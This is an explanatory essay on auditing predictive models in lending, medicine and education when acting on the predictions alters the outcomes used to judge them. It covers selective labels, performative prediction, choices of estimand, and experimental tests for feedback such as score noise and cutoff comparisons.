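# Auditing AI systems whose deployment changes the data they are judged against

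## How a deployed model changes the data it is judged on

An auditor of a predictive AI system checks whether it is accurate, fair and safe enough for its use. To measure accuracy, the auditor usually compares the system's past predictions with what happened and counts how often they agree. This method assumes that the outcomes would have been the same without the predictions. The assumption is close to true for weather forecasts, but it often fails for a system that helps decide who gets a loan or a hospital bed, because people act on the predictions, and their actions change the outcome or determine whether anyone learns it. The result is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data that people later use to train or judge it.

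D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. Human loan officers decided on the applications, and the company recorded repayment only for the loans they approved. If the model predicted default on an approved loan, the company could check the prediction against the repayment data and so learn whether the model would have avoided the officers' bad loans. But if the model would have lent to someone an officer had refused, there was no loan, so the company could not learn whether that person would have repaid. It needed to know this to weigh wider access to credit against its own solvency.

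### What an audit counts

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and 200 of them would default if they got one. A model flags 250 applicants as likely defaulters, and 150 of those 250 would in fact default. Auditors describe such a result with a few standard measures:

- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be true cases: 150 of 250, or 60%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags: 150 of 200, or 75%.
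- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model leaves unflagged: 700 of 800, or 87.5%.

All three figures depend on whether applicants "would default if they got one". Statisticians call this a potential outcome, written Y(a), which is what would happen to a case under action a, whether or not anyone took that action. Each applicant has a Y(loan) and a Y(refusal), and the lender sees at most one of them. Y(refusal) matters little here because nobody can default on a loan they never received. The percentages above describe Y(loan) for all 1,000 applicants, which a lender cannot fully observe if it refuses anyone.

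### Four ways the comparison fails

**The lending decision determines which outcomes are recorded.** If the lender refuses everyone the model flags, its books will show 750 loans and 50 defaults. Because none of these borrowers was flagged, the model's sensitivity on the recorded data is zero, its specificity is 100%, and its PPV cannot be computed. If loan officers instead overrule the model for 50 flagged applicants who made a good impression in person, and 15 of those default, the recorded PPV is 30%, the sensitivity 23% and the specificity 95%. The model has not changed, and none of these figures is close to the true values.

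*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) named the problem that arises when a decision determines whether an outcome is observed. In its bail example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. The problem affects training as well as auditing. A model fitted to such data estimates P(Y | X, D=1), the chance of the outcome among people with features X whom the decision-maker selected, but the user wants P(Y | X), the chance among everyone with those features (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018).

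Medical researchers have long called a closely related problem verification bias. Suppose a test catches 80 of 100 cancers, and doctors order a biopsy for every patient who tests positive but for only one in ten who test negative. Biopsies will find about two of the 20 missed cancers, so the test will seem to catch 80 of 82. The error is the opposite of the one in the lending case because here doctors check mainly the flagged people's outcomes. An auditor who knows only that outcomes are missing cannot tell whether the model looks too good or too bad.

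The missing outcomes also hide one party's losses more than the other's. D'Amour points out that in lending, the loss from a bad loan appears in the lender's accounts, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant and cannot be observed. Statisticians need further data or assumptions to estimate or bound the missing outcomes.

A model's prediction can change the outcome it is judged against. Hospitals use models to estimate which patients are likely to return soon after discharge. As Fybish and Susnjak (2025) explain in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a high score may trigger follow-up care that prevents the return. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without extra care, and the follow-up keeps 25 of those 40 at home. The records show 15 readmissions, so the model's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who return, appears to be 15%.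 It would have been 40% without the follow-up, so the model looks less accurate because it helped 25 people. Fybish and Susnjak also describe a model that predicts death, where doctors see a high score, withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. That prediction counts as correct even if treatment would have saved the patient.

*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats such intervention effects separately from selective labels. The distinction matters in practice because the hospital has an outcome on file for every patient, so checking for missing data won't reveal the problem. Each outcome was observed under the action taken, and the auditor may need the outcome under a different action.

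People may respond to a deployed model by changing the behavior it measures or by leaving the pool it judges. Loan applicants who know that a model looks at credit card use may change how they use their cards. Their scores improve whether or not they have become more likely to repay, which weakens the link between card use and repayment that the model learned from earlier applicants. Others may stop applying. Fybish and Susnjak describe a sampling feedback loop, in which decisions change the relative sizes of groups in the data and, in extreme cases, eliminate a group from it. Accuracy measured on this year's applicants then leaves out the people whom last year's decisions drove away.

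**The system's output enters the reference data.** For example, billing software might propose a diagnosis code for each hospital visit, and a clerk who is short of time might accept most of the proposals. If an auditor compares the software's codes with the codes on file a year later and finds 97% agreement, some of that agreement reflects correct coding and some reflects only the clerk's habit of accepting. The auditor cannot separate the two using the file, because the clerk saw the software's proposal before choosing each code. AI-written web pages create a similar problem for testing language models.

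These changes differ from ordinary drift, in which data change for reasons outside the system. Fybish and Susnjak give the ageing of a population as an outside cause, and contrast it with a triage model that alters which patients arrive at the hospital. In either case, the auditor sees performance figures change after deployment. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to ask whether the data would have changed in the same way if nobody had used the model. A before-and-after comparison cannot answer this alone, since a recession may begin in the week a credit model goes live. The answer also affects the decision to retrain. If a recession raised defaults, retraining on recent data adapts the model to conditions it did not create. But if defaults rose because of interest rates the lender set using the model, retraining fits the next model to defaults that the last one caused.

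### From economic forecasts to performative prediction

Economists were arguing about predictions that alter their own targets a century ago. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern held that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast published with authority would change the activity it described. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts the reply given in 1954 by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, in a separate paper, by Herbert Simon. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ, with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line where outcome equals forecast at some point. A forecast at that point comes true even though publishing it affected the outcome.

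*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the same question through sociology, from Robert Merton's 1948 essay on the self-fulfilling prophecy to Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a study of how financial models shape markets. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes statements such as "I apologize" that perform the act they name (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

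Machine learning took up the idea late. Its standard theory assumes a fixed distribution of data, from which a model learns and on which its users then judge it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replaced the fixed distribution with a distribution map. Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, the numbers that specify it. Then D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying that model. Their introductory case is a bank that estimates an elevated risk of default, charges a higher interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. Performative risk is the average loss (the penalty for error) that a model incurs on the data it brings about:

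PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here z is one case, with its features and outcome, and E denotes the average. The letter θ appears twice, once for the model under evaluation and once for the model that produced the data. In an ordinary audit of a proposed replacement, these are different models, because the auditor scores the new model on data that the old one helped produce.

A model can therefore be best in two senses. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model is scored on the data it produces. If deployment does not affect the data, the two definitions are equivalent.

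### Why a stable model can be the worse one

Stability matters because routine retraining tends to lead to it. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature X equals +1 or −1, the model assigns heads a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the real effect of the feature, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a model trained before any deployment learns θ = 0.2. Deploying it changes the coin's true probabilities, and retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, when X = +1, the model assigns heads a 75% probability and heads comes up 75% of the time.

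The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. When X = +1, the model with this value gives heads a probability of 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. It would therefore fail a calibration check, which compares predicted with observed frequencies, while the stable model would pass. Yet the optimal model has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.1875, because its stronger prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

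The gap can be much wider. Perdomo constructs a case with no features, in which the outcome closely follows the forecast. After a forecast p of one half or less, the event happens with probability p + 0.01, and after a higher forecast, it happens with probability p − 0.01. For a model that always forecasts 50% and one that always forecasts 0%, the average squared errors depend on which of the two was in use when the data were collected.

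| Model being scored | On data produced by the 50% forecast | On data produced by the 0% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always forecasts 0% | 0.51 | 0.01 |

An auditor who arrives while the 50% forecast is in use has only the data in the left-hand column. In that data the alternative has about twice the error, so the auditor sees no reason to switch. The 50% model is therefore stable within this pair, even though switching would cut the error from 0.25 to 0.01, a factor of 25. Perdomo shows that when the forecaster may choose any number, choosing at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it gives forecasts that agree with outcomes to within any tolerance, under every continuous test, but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

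Auditors should not simply demand the optimal model. In the same example, forecasts of 0% and 100% both have an error of 0.01, because the first makes the event very unlikely and the second makes it almost certain. If the event is a default, the first forecast nearly eliminates defaults, while the equally accurate second one causes almost every borrower to default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to achieve a low performative risk. A model can fit the data as they are, which they call learning, or move the data to where they are easier to fit, which they call steering. When the forecast changes from 50% to 0%, the learning part is a loss of 0.51 and the steering part subtracts 0.50, leaving 0.01. Whether that steering is welcome depends on what happens to people, which squared error does not measure.

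Regular retraining does not protect against a bad stable point either. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is sufficiently well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that even under these conditions, the stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. In one of its examples, with suitable numbers, the performative risk is −0.25θ² and each round of retraining multiplies the model parameter θ by 0.75. Starting from θ = 1, the risk rises from −0.25 towards its maximum of zero, even though every update is the best available fit to the latest data.

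According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, an auditor can confirm that a model is stable using data from one deployment, by retraining on those data and checking whether the same model results. To confirm that the model is optimal, the auditor must know how every alternative would perform on the data its own deployment would produce, which records from the current model generally do not contain.

Selective labels can make a stability check misleading even when the model doesn't change anyone's behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example in which every applicant would repay a loan. Nine in ten applicants have a feature value of −1 and the rest have +1. The model has a single parameter θ, which runs from 0 to some cap, and raising one group's predicted chance of repayment lowers the other's. On complete data the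 best choice is θ = 0, which gives everyone a 50% chance. But once the lender deploys any positive θ, only the +1 group gets loans. They all repay, so retraining on their records pushes θ to the cap. With a cap of 4, the model predicts a 98% chance of repayment for the people it accepts and 2% for those it refuses. Further retraining changes nothing and the model fits the recorded data almost perfectly, yet 90% of applicants are refused loans they would have repaid.

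The basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) makes the response depend on the population's current state as well, so data can keep shifting under an unchanged model, and some groups can adapt sooner than others. In one version, a fixed fraction of the remaining adjustment happens in each period. Suppose a model will eventually raise the default rate from 10% to 20%, and a fifth of the remaining gap closes every month. An audit would find a default rate of 12% after one month and nearly 17% after five, even though the model has not changed.

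## Choosing which accuracy the audit will measure

An auditor who checks a clinical model's predictions has to decide which outcomes to compare them with. These could be the outcomes patients would have had without treatment, those they would have had under a particular treatment, or those that occurred. Each choice gives a different estimand, the exact quantity to be measured, and the auditor should choose the estimand before the method. A hospital may also want to know whether its patients do better because staff use the model, but it cannot learn this from any accuracy figure.

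Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. If staff ignored the flags and gave everyone ordinary care, 100 of the flagged patients (50%) and 40 of the other 800 (5%) would deteriorate. The PPV would be 50%, and the sensitivity would be 100 of 140, or 71%.

Now suppose staff give every flagged patient an extra treatment that halves the risk. The model flags the same patients as before, but only 50 of them deteriorate instead of 100, so the recorded PPV falls to 25%. Sensitivity falls to 50 of 90, or 56%, because the 40 unflagged cases now make up a larger share of the total.

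If staff instead take a flag to mean that further effort is futile and neglect these patients, their risk might rise to 75%. Fifty more patients would then deteriorate, which would raise the PPV to 75% and the sensitivity to 79% (150 of 190) and make the model look more accurate.

| | Staff ignore flags | Treatment halves the risk | Neglect raises the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases among 200 flagged | 100 | 50 | 150 |
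| Cases among 800 unflagged | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| PPV | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 56% | 79% |
| Specificity | 88% | 84% | 94% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. For a yes/no flag, it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity.

### Four estimands

**Accuracy without intervention** compares the predictions with Y(0), the outcome each patient would have had with ordinary care alone. A doctor deciding whether to start a treatment needs this figure because the decision depends on what would happen without it. Once staff respond to flags, the records contain Y(0) only for untreated patients, who are often atypical. Suppose half of the 200 flagged patients have a 70% risk and half have a 30% risk, and doctors treat 80 of the sicker patients but only 20 of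 the others. Among the 100 flagged patients left untreated, 38 deteriorate. An auditor who looks only at them gets a PPV of 38% instead of 50%.

Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, warn against the "subset approach", which measures accuracy only in the patients who followed a given treatment plan. They instead weight those patients so that they represent everyone. This requires records of whatever influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome, and it requires overlap, meaning that every relevant kind of patient had some chance of following the plan. Random assignment of treatment avoids the need to know why doctors treated some patients and not others.

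Adding treatment to the model as an input does not solve the problem. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a cardiovascular model built on records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model estimates a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the estimate to 8%. This is probably because doctors prescribed the drug to people with a history of high blood pressure, which also raised their risk and which the model left out. The lower estimate is not a reason to stop the drug.

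**Accuracy under a stated intervention** compares the predictions with Y(a) for an action the auditor specifies, such as giving everyone the extra treatment. Doctors choosing between treatments need this measure for each option. If the treatment would halve anyone's risk, giving it to all 1,000 patients would leave 50 cases among flagged patients and 20 among unflagged ones. The PPV would be 25%, the same as in the hospital's records, but the sensitivity would be 71% instead of 56%. The sensitivity differs because only the flagged patients in the records were treated.

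*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to hospital readmissions, defining one positive predictive value for patients with a follow-up appointment and another for patients without one. Each prediction must be compared with outcomes under the same action. If a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 25% with it, an auditor who compares the untreated forecast with treated outcomes will wrongly conclude that the model overestimates risk. Measuring this kind of accuracy requires the same data as measuring accuracy without intervention, plus a record of when each treatment started and stopped. Keogh and Van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies on predictions of this kind, none of which had assessed performance.

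To measure **accuracy on outcomes as they occurred**, auditors compare the predictions with the recorded outcomes, whatever treatment each patient received. A manager planning beds needs this figure, and so does a patient who wants to know their prospects with the care they are likely to get. Routine records are enough if they continue after treatment begins. But the result applies only while staff keep treating similar patients in the same way.

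Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model intended to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, because in the past such patients had often received intensive hospital care. The prediction matched the recorded outcomes, but sending those patients home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

The same mismatch affects QRISK3, which British doctors use to estimate ten-year cardiovascular risk. Its developers ignored statins that people started during the study, so its estimates describe a population in which some people will take statins. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* reports that British guidelines recommend considering statins when the QRISK estimate exceeds 10%. For that decision, doctors need to know the patient's risk without statins.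 If statins work, that risk is higher than the estimate, so some people who should qualify may fall below the threshold.

**The effect of using the model** is the difference between patients' outcomes when staff have the model and when they do not. A hospital needs to know this effect to decide whether to adopt or keep the model. In the example, the treatment prevents 50 cases, but all 50 are due to the model only if nobody would have received the treatment without the model. If doctors would have treated a random half of the flagged patients anyway, 115 patients would have deteriorated without the model and 90 with it, so using the model prevented 25 cases.

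The most direct way to measure this effect is a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns whole hospitals or teams to use the model or continue without it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, note that these trials are expensive and can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date. If a trial is not feasible, van Geloven and colleagues suggest reanalysing earlier treatment trials to estimate what would have happened under the model's decision rule, or using detailed observational records.

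The choice of estimand can greatly change the estimated risk in real data. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, of whom 749 later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting hemodialysis, it estimated a 59–62% chance of dying within ten years if nobody received transplants. With transplants allocated as they were in the data, the chance was 43%. The chance of dying before getting a transplant was 34%, and the chance of being alive without one after ten years was 5%.

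An auditor who compared the 59–62% estimate with recorded deaths would conclude that it was 16 to 19 percentage points too high, even if it was right. Developers often do not give enough information to prevent this mistake. In a review the same paper cites, five of 16 models predicting death on dialysis came with no explanation of how their developers had handled transplants.

### How harm can make a model look accurate

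A prediction is self-fulfilling if people's response to it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if their response makes it less likely. In the example, neglect makes the flags self-fulfilling and treatment makes them self-defeating. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when a model can harm patients while its AUC holds steady or rises.

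For simplicity, the argument assumes that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one. It also assumes that the model divides patients into two groups by a single yes/no feature, that the new rule treats only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, and that the relative sizes of the groups stay the same. The new rule therefore changes the care of exactly one group. If that group already had the worse prognosis and the change harms it, the gap between the groups widens, and the model separates good outcomes from bad ones better than before.

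In their example, a cancer centre wants to reduce its use of palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients it expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit.

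Suppose each group has 100 patients and, when everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive six months. If radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, the new rule leaves that group's 60 survivors unchanged. If the number of survivors in the fast-growing group falls to 20, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 even though 20 more patients die.

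An auditor therefore cannot interpret a change in AUC without knowing whose care changed. Under these premises, a rise means harm if care changed for the group with the worse prognosis, and benefit if it changed for the group with the better prognosis. A fall means the reverse. In simulations where the treatment helped on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

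The argument does not show that high accuracy generally signals harm. Under the theorem, AUC falls if staff give high-risk patients a treatment that helps everyone. Harm that raises AUC is a greater concern where a poor prognosis leads to less care, as when doctors ration ventilators or try to avoid overtreating patients with small cell lung cancer. The premise that doctors previously treated everyone or no one is also unrealistic for many hospitals. The authors recommend their AUC rule only for checking models that hospitals have already deployed without proper evaluation. For new models, they prefer a cluster randomised trial.

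Retraining can entrench the harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine an intensive care unit that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. Its model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The unit stops giving ECMO to such patients, they die, and a model retrained on their records predicts 0% survival.

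Some of these patients would have died even with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. The records look the same in both cases, so the unit cannot learn from them which patients ECMO would have saved. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would reduce the circularity, but if the unit denied ECMO to every such patient, it would have no outcomes free of that influence to learn from.

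### Is it enough for a forecast to come true?

There is a case for judging forecasts only by what happens after people act on them. An auditor can check recorded outcomes directly, whereas outcomes without treatment are partly hypothetical. Someone planning their life around a forecast also has good reason to want it to match what will happen to them.

Perdomo shows that forecasters can meet this standard in very general conditions. Let x stand for a person's features, p for the forecast and y for the outcome. A forecast is valid if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero for every test c in a chosen collection, with outcomes measured after people have seen the forecast. If c always equals 1, the average forecast must match the average outcome. Other tests require a match within a group, such as older patients or people with similar forecasts. Unlike the proofs of Simon and of Grunberg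 and Modigliani, Perdomo's covers outcomes that respond abruptly to the forecast and gives an efficient way to find valid forecasts. It requires that forecasts do not change people's features and that the forecaster may choose partly at random.

The flagged patients show why a forecast may have to be randomized to be accurate. Suppose staff treat anyone whose forecast risk is above 30%. Any forecast above 30% is then too high, because 25% of treated patients deteriorate, and any forecast of 30% or less is too low, because 50% of untreated patients do. But a forecaster could give a random 80% of these patients a forecast just above 30% and the rest a forecast just below it. The overall rate would then be 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%, almost exactly what was forecast. However, 60 flagged patients would deteriorate, compared with 50 if staff treated them all.

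One valid forecast can also do more harm than another. Suppose staff neglect patients with a forecast above 60% and give everyone else ordinary care. For the 200 flagged patients, a forecast of 50% and a forecast of 75% would each come true. The higher forecast causes 50 more cases, yet its average squared error is lower, 0.1875 against 0.25. Perdomo accepts that valid forecasts can be undesirable. Validity is a reasonable requirement for a forecast that people will plan around, but an auditor should not treat it as evidence that the forecast helps them.

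Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their two-group setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. For example, a 50% forecast for the flagged patients can match outcomes in both periods only if the change in care had no effect on their risk. This is consistent with Perdomo's result, which requires forecasts to match outcomes only after deployment. The proof depends on each group being uniform. In a mixed group, a treatment could help half the patients and harm the other half equally, leaving the model calibrated even though the decision to treat mattered greatly.

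Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, propose a way to avoid choosing between accurate forecasts and better outcomes. Their method uses data from randomly assigned decisions to learn how an outcome, such as a student graduating, depends on each possible decision, rather than making a single forecast per person. Decision-makers can then use the same model for different goals. For a flagged patient in the running example, a complete model would give a risk of 50% with ordinary care, 25% with treatment and 75% with neglect. An auditor could check each figure for accuracy under a stated intervention, and a doctor could see which action to take.

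### A rule for choosing

The auditor should first ask what decision the audit will inform and what could change as a result. If someone will use the predictions to choose a treatment, the auditor needs outcomes under each available option. If treatment practice will stay the same and someone only needs to plan around it, recorded outcomes are enough. If the decision is whether to use the model, the auditor should compare outcomes with and without it. The figures below assume that staff treat every flagged patient, that the treatment would halve anyone's risk, and that nobody would receive it without the model.

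| Decision | Estimand | Result in the example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to start treatment | Accuracy without intervention | PPV 50%, sensitivity 71% | Random assignment, or records that explain who went untreated |
| Which treatment to give | Accuracy under each stated intervention | If all are treated: PPV 25%, sensitivity 71% | The same for each option, with treatment dates |
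| How many beds to plan for | Accuracy on outcomes as they occurred | PPV 25%, sensitivity 56% | Complete records under stable practice |
| Whether to keep the model | Effect of using the model | 50 fewer cases | Ideally, a cluster randomised trial |

An audit may need more than one of these estimands. The same choice arises when an auditor compares error rates between groups or monitors a model over time. The auditor should write down the choice before seeing any results. Otherwise, a vendor could report whichever figure is higher, using the untreated PPV of 50% when treatment has lowered the recorded PPV to 25%, and the recorded PPV when neglect has raised it to 75%.

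## Testing whether the model influences its own outcomes

An auditor can treat recorded outcomes as the outcomes people would have had without the model only if the model does not influence what gets recorded. The auditor can test for this influence, but comparing flagged cases with unflagged ones is not a valid test. If the model predicts well, the flagged cases will turn out worse even if nobody sees the flags. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) points out that this comparison will often detect an influence where there is none, because developers train a classifier to separate the two groups.

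The auditor needs similar cases that received different scores. Adding random noise to the scores is the most reliable way to get such cases. Cutoffs, staged rollouts and logged predictions can also provide them, but usually require stronger assumptions.

### Adding noise to the scores

The simplest experiment is to hide the score for a random group of cases, which Fybish and Susnjak call a hold-out set. But a model may feed so many other systems that nobody knows what they would do without it. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) instead proposes adding a small amount of random noise to each prediction. The noise is unrelated to anything about the case, so if later events vary with it, the prediction must have affected them.

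Suppose a hospital scores 20,000 patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of readmission. The software adds 5 points to a random half of the scores and subtracts 5 from the rest, and staff see only the altered scores. Later, 12.0% of the patients with raised scores return to hospital, compared with 10.5% of those with lowered scores. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88/10,000 + 0.105 × 0.895/10,000) ≈ 0.0045,

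or 0.45 percentage points. The difference is therefore 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 2.4. Because the interval excludes zero, the auditor has good evidence that the scores affect readmissions. Here they are self-fulfilling. If high scores triggered follow-up care that worked, the patients with raised scores would return less often.

The average can hide a large effect on a few people. If staff act only on scores above 30, the noise changes care only for patients whose original score was between 25 and 35. If there are 2,000 such patients, the effect among them is 15 points. The test gives no information about patients with an original score of 80, because staff would treat them the same way whether the noise raised or lowered their score.

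Smaller noise disturbs the service less but is harder to learn from. Wager and colleagues show that precision depends on the variance of the noise relative to the natural variance of what the auditor measures. Halving the change to 2.5 points would roughly halve the expected difference, so the hospital would need about 80,000 patients for an equally convincing result.

Wager and colleagues measured the effect on a model's later predictions rather than on outcomes. They describe a search engine that features results it classifies as news. Featured results get more clicks, and the model treats clicks as a sign of news, so its next prediction is higher. Their method assumes that

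next prediction = prediction without feedback + f(published prediction).

To estimate f, the analyst first fits a curve that predicts each case's next prediction from its current one before noise is added. The analyst then fits f to how the curve's errors vary with the noise. The method doesn't require knowing how the feedback happens, but it cannot detect a shift that affects every case equally, such as staff becoming more cautious because a model exists.

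Their pilot tested a classifier from a working search engine on historical records, without adding noise to its live predictions. They fitted the classifier to half of about 100,000 records and simulated feedback in the other half over five periods. The noise they used had a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, which moves a 50% prediction by about 2.5 percentage points. The estimate recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the simulation broke the formula's additive assumption. This is evidence that the method can detect feedback, but not that the search engine had any.

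A noise test can mislead if the noise changes whose outcomes the auditor sees. When a lender refuses high-risk applicants, raising risk scores removes some marginal applicants from the loan book. The default rate among the remaining borrowers may then fall, even if the score affects nobody's ability to repay. If the share of cases with a recorded outcome differs between the two groups, that is a warning sign. Weighting by known probabilities can sometimes correct the resulting bias.

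Another problem arises when patients compete for limited help. If the hospital has only 500 follow-up appointments, raising one patient's score may take an appointment from another. The test could then find a difference between the groups even if the total number of readmissions stayed the same.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

Many organisations convert a score into a label at a fixed cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff have nearly the same score but different labels, so a jump in outcomes there suggests that the label caused the difference. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

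*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used this design to evaluate Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. The state's education department launched the system in 2012 to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It labelled students low, moderate or high risk. Schools were supposed to help high-risk students first, so the high-risk label should have made graduation more likely.

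The system attached a margin of error to each score, usually about 0.03. It labeled students high-risk if their score plus the margin was below 0.785, and low-risk if their score minus the margin was above 0.785. The researchers took students whose adjusted score was close to the cutoff (within 0.01 on either side in the main analysis), fitted a straight line to graduation outcomes on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

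| Change in label | Band on each side | Change in graduation rate (points) | 95% interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | 0.005 | +5.7 | −4 to 15.5 | 952 |
| Moderate to high | 0.01 | +4.8 | −2 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Moderate to high | 0.02 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 | 3,461 |
| Low to moderate | 0.01 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

The researchers had data on about 215,000 students, but fewer than 2,000 were close enough to the high-risk cutoff for the main analysis. The interval includes zero, but it also includes very important gains. Perdomo and colleagues note that 5 points is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The effect would have had to be nearly 10 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result is therefore inconclusive and does not show that the labels had no effect.

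The design assumes that, apart from the label's effect, a student's chance of graduating changes smoothly with the score. This would be false if staff could move particular students across the cutoff, or if another programme used the same one. The usual warning signs are a cluster of students just on one side of the cutoff and a difference in background characteristics between the two sides. Perdomo and colleagues found no clustering, and attendance and demographics were similar on both sides. The estimate for the high-risk label more than halved as the band of scores around the cutoff widened, although the interval around each estimate included zero.

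A cutoff comparison measures only the effect of changing the label for people near the cutoff. Wisconsin schools could see the scores as well as the labels. If counsellors ranked students by score and ignored the labels, the system could affect many students without producing any jump at the cutoff.

### Staggering the rollout

An organisation can also introduce a model at some sites before others and compare them. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of the German employment service testing a model in randomly selected job centres, or only in Bavaria, and observing whether jobseekers leave unemployment. Random selection is much better, because Bavaria's economy might improve for reasons unrelated to the model.

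If managers have already chosen which centres get the model first, the auditor can use the later ones to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose the share of jobseekers who find work within six months rises from 40% to 46% at the early centres, and from 41% to 44% at centres still waiting for the model. The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the model, which is doubtful if their trends differed before the launch. A similar gain when the remaining centres receive the model would make the estimate more credible.

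A rollout measures the effect of the whole system, including any change in staff habits. It also avoids the problem with limited appointments, because moving an appointment between patients at the same hospital changes the hospital's total only if it changes how many people benefit. But effects can still spread between sites. If neighbouring job centres serve the same employers, people at one centre may take jobs that people at the other would have got.

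The main difficulty is the small number of sites. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial in 73 American schools, with about 38,000 students, that randomly assigned early warning systems to about half the schools. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

Students at the same school share teachers and neighbourhoods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated students. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of students per school and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between schools. If ρ were 5%, the 38,000 students would provide about as much information as 1,400 independent ones.

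### Learning the effect from logged predictions

An auditor who cannot run an experiment may still have logs of people's features X, the predictions Ŷ they received, and their outcomes Y. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when such logs are enough to estimate

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. Their method is to train a second model that predicts Y from both X and Ŷ. If it works, the auditor can enter the predictions of a proposed replacement and estimate the outcomes before anyone deploys it.

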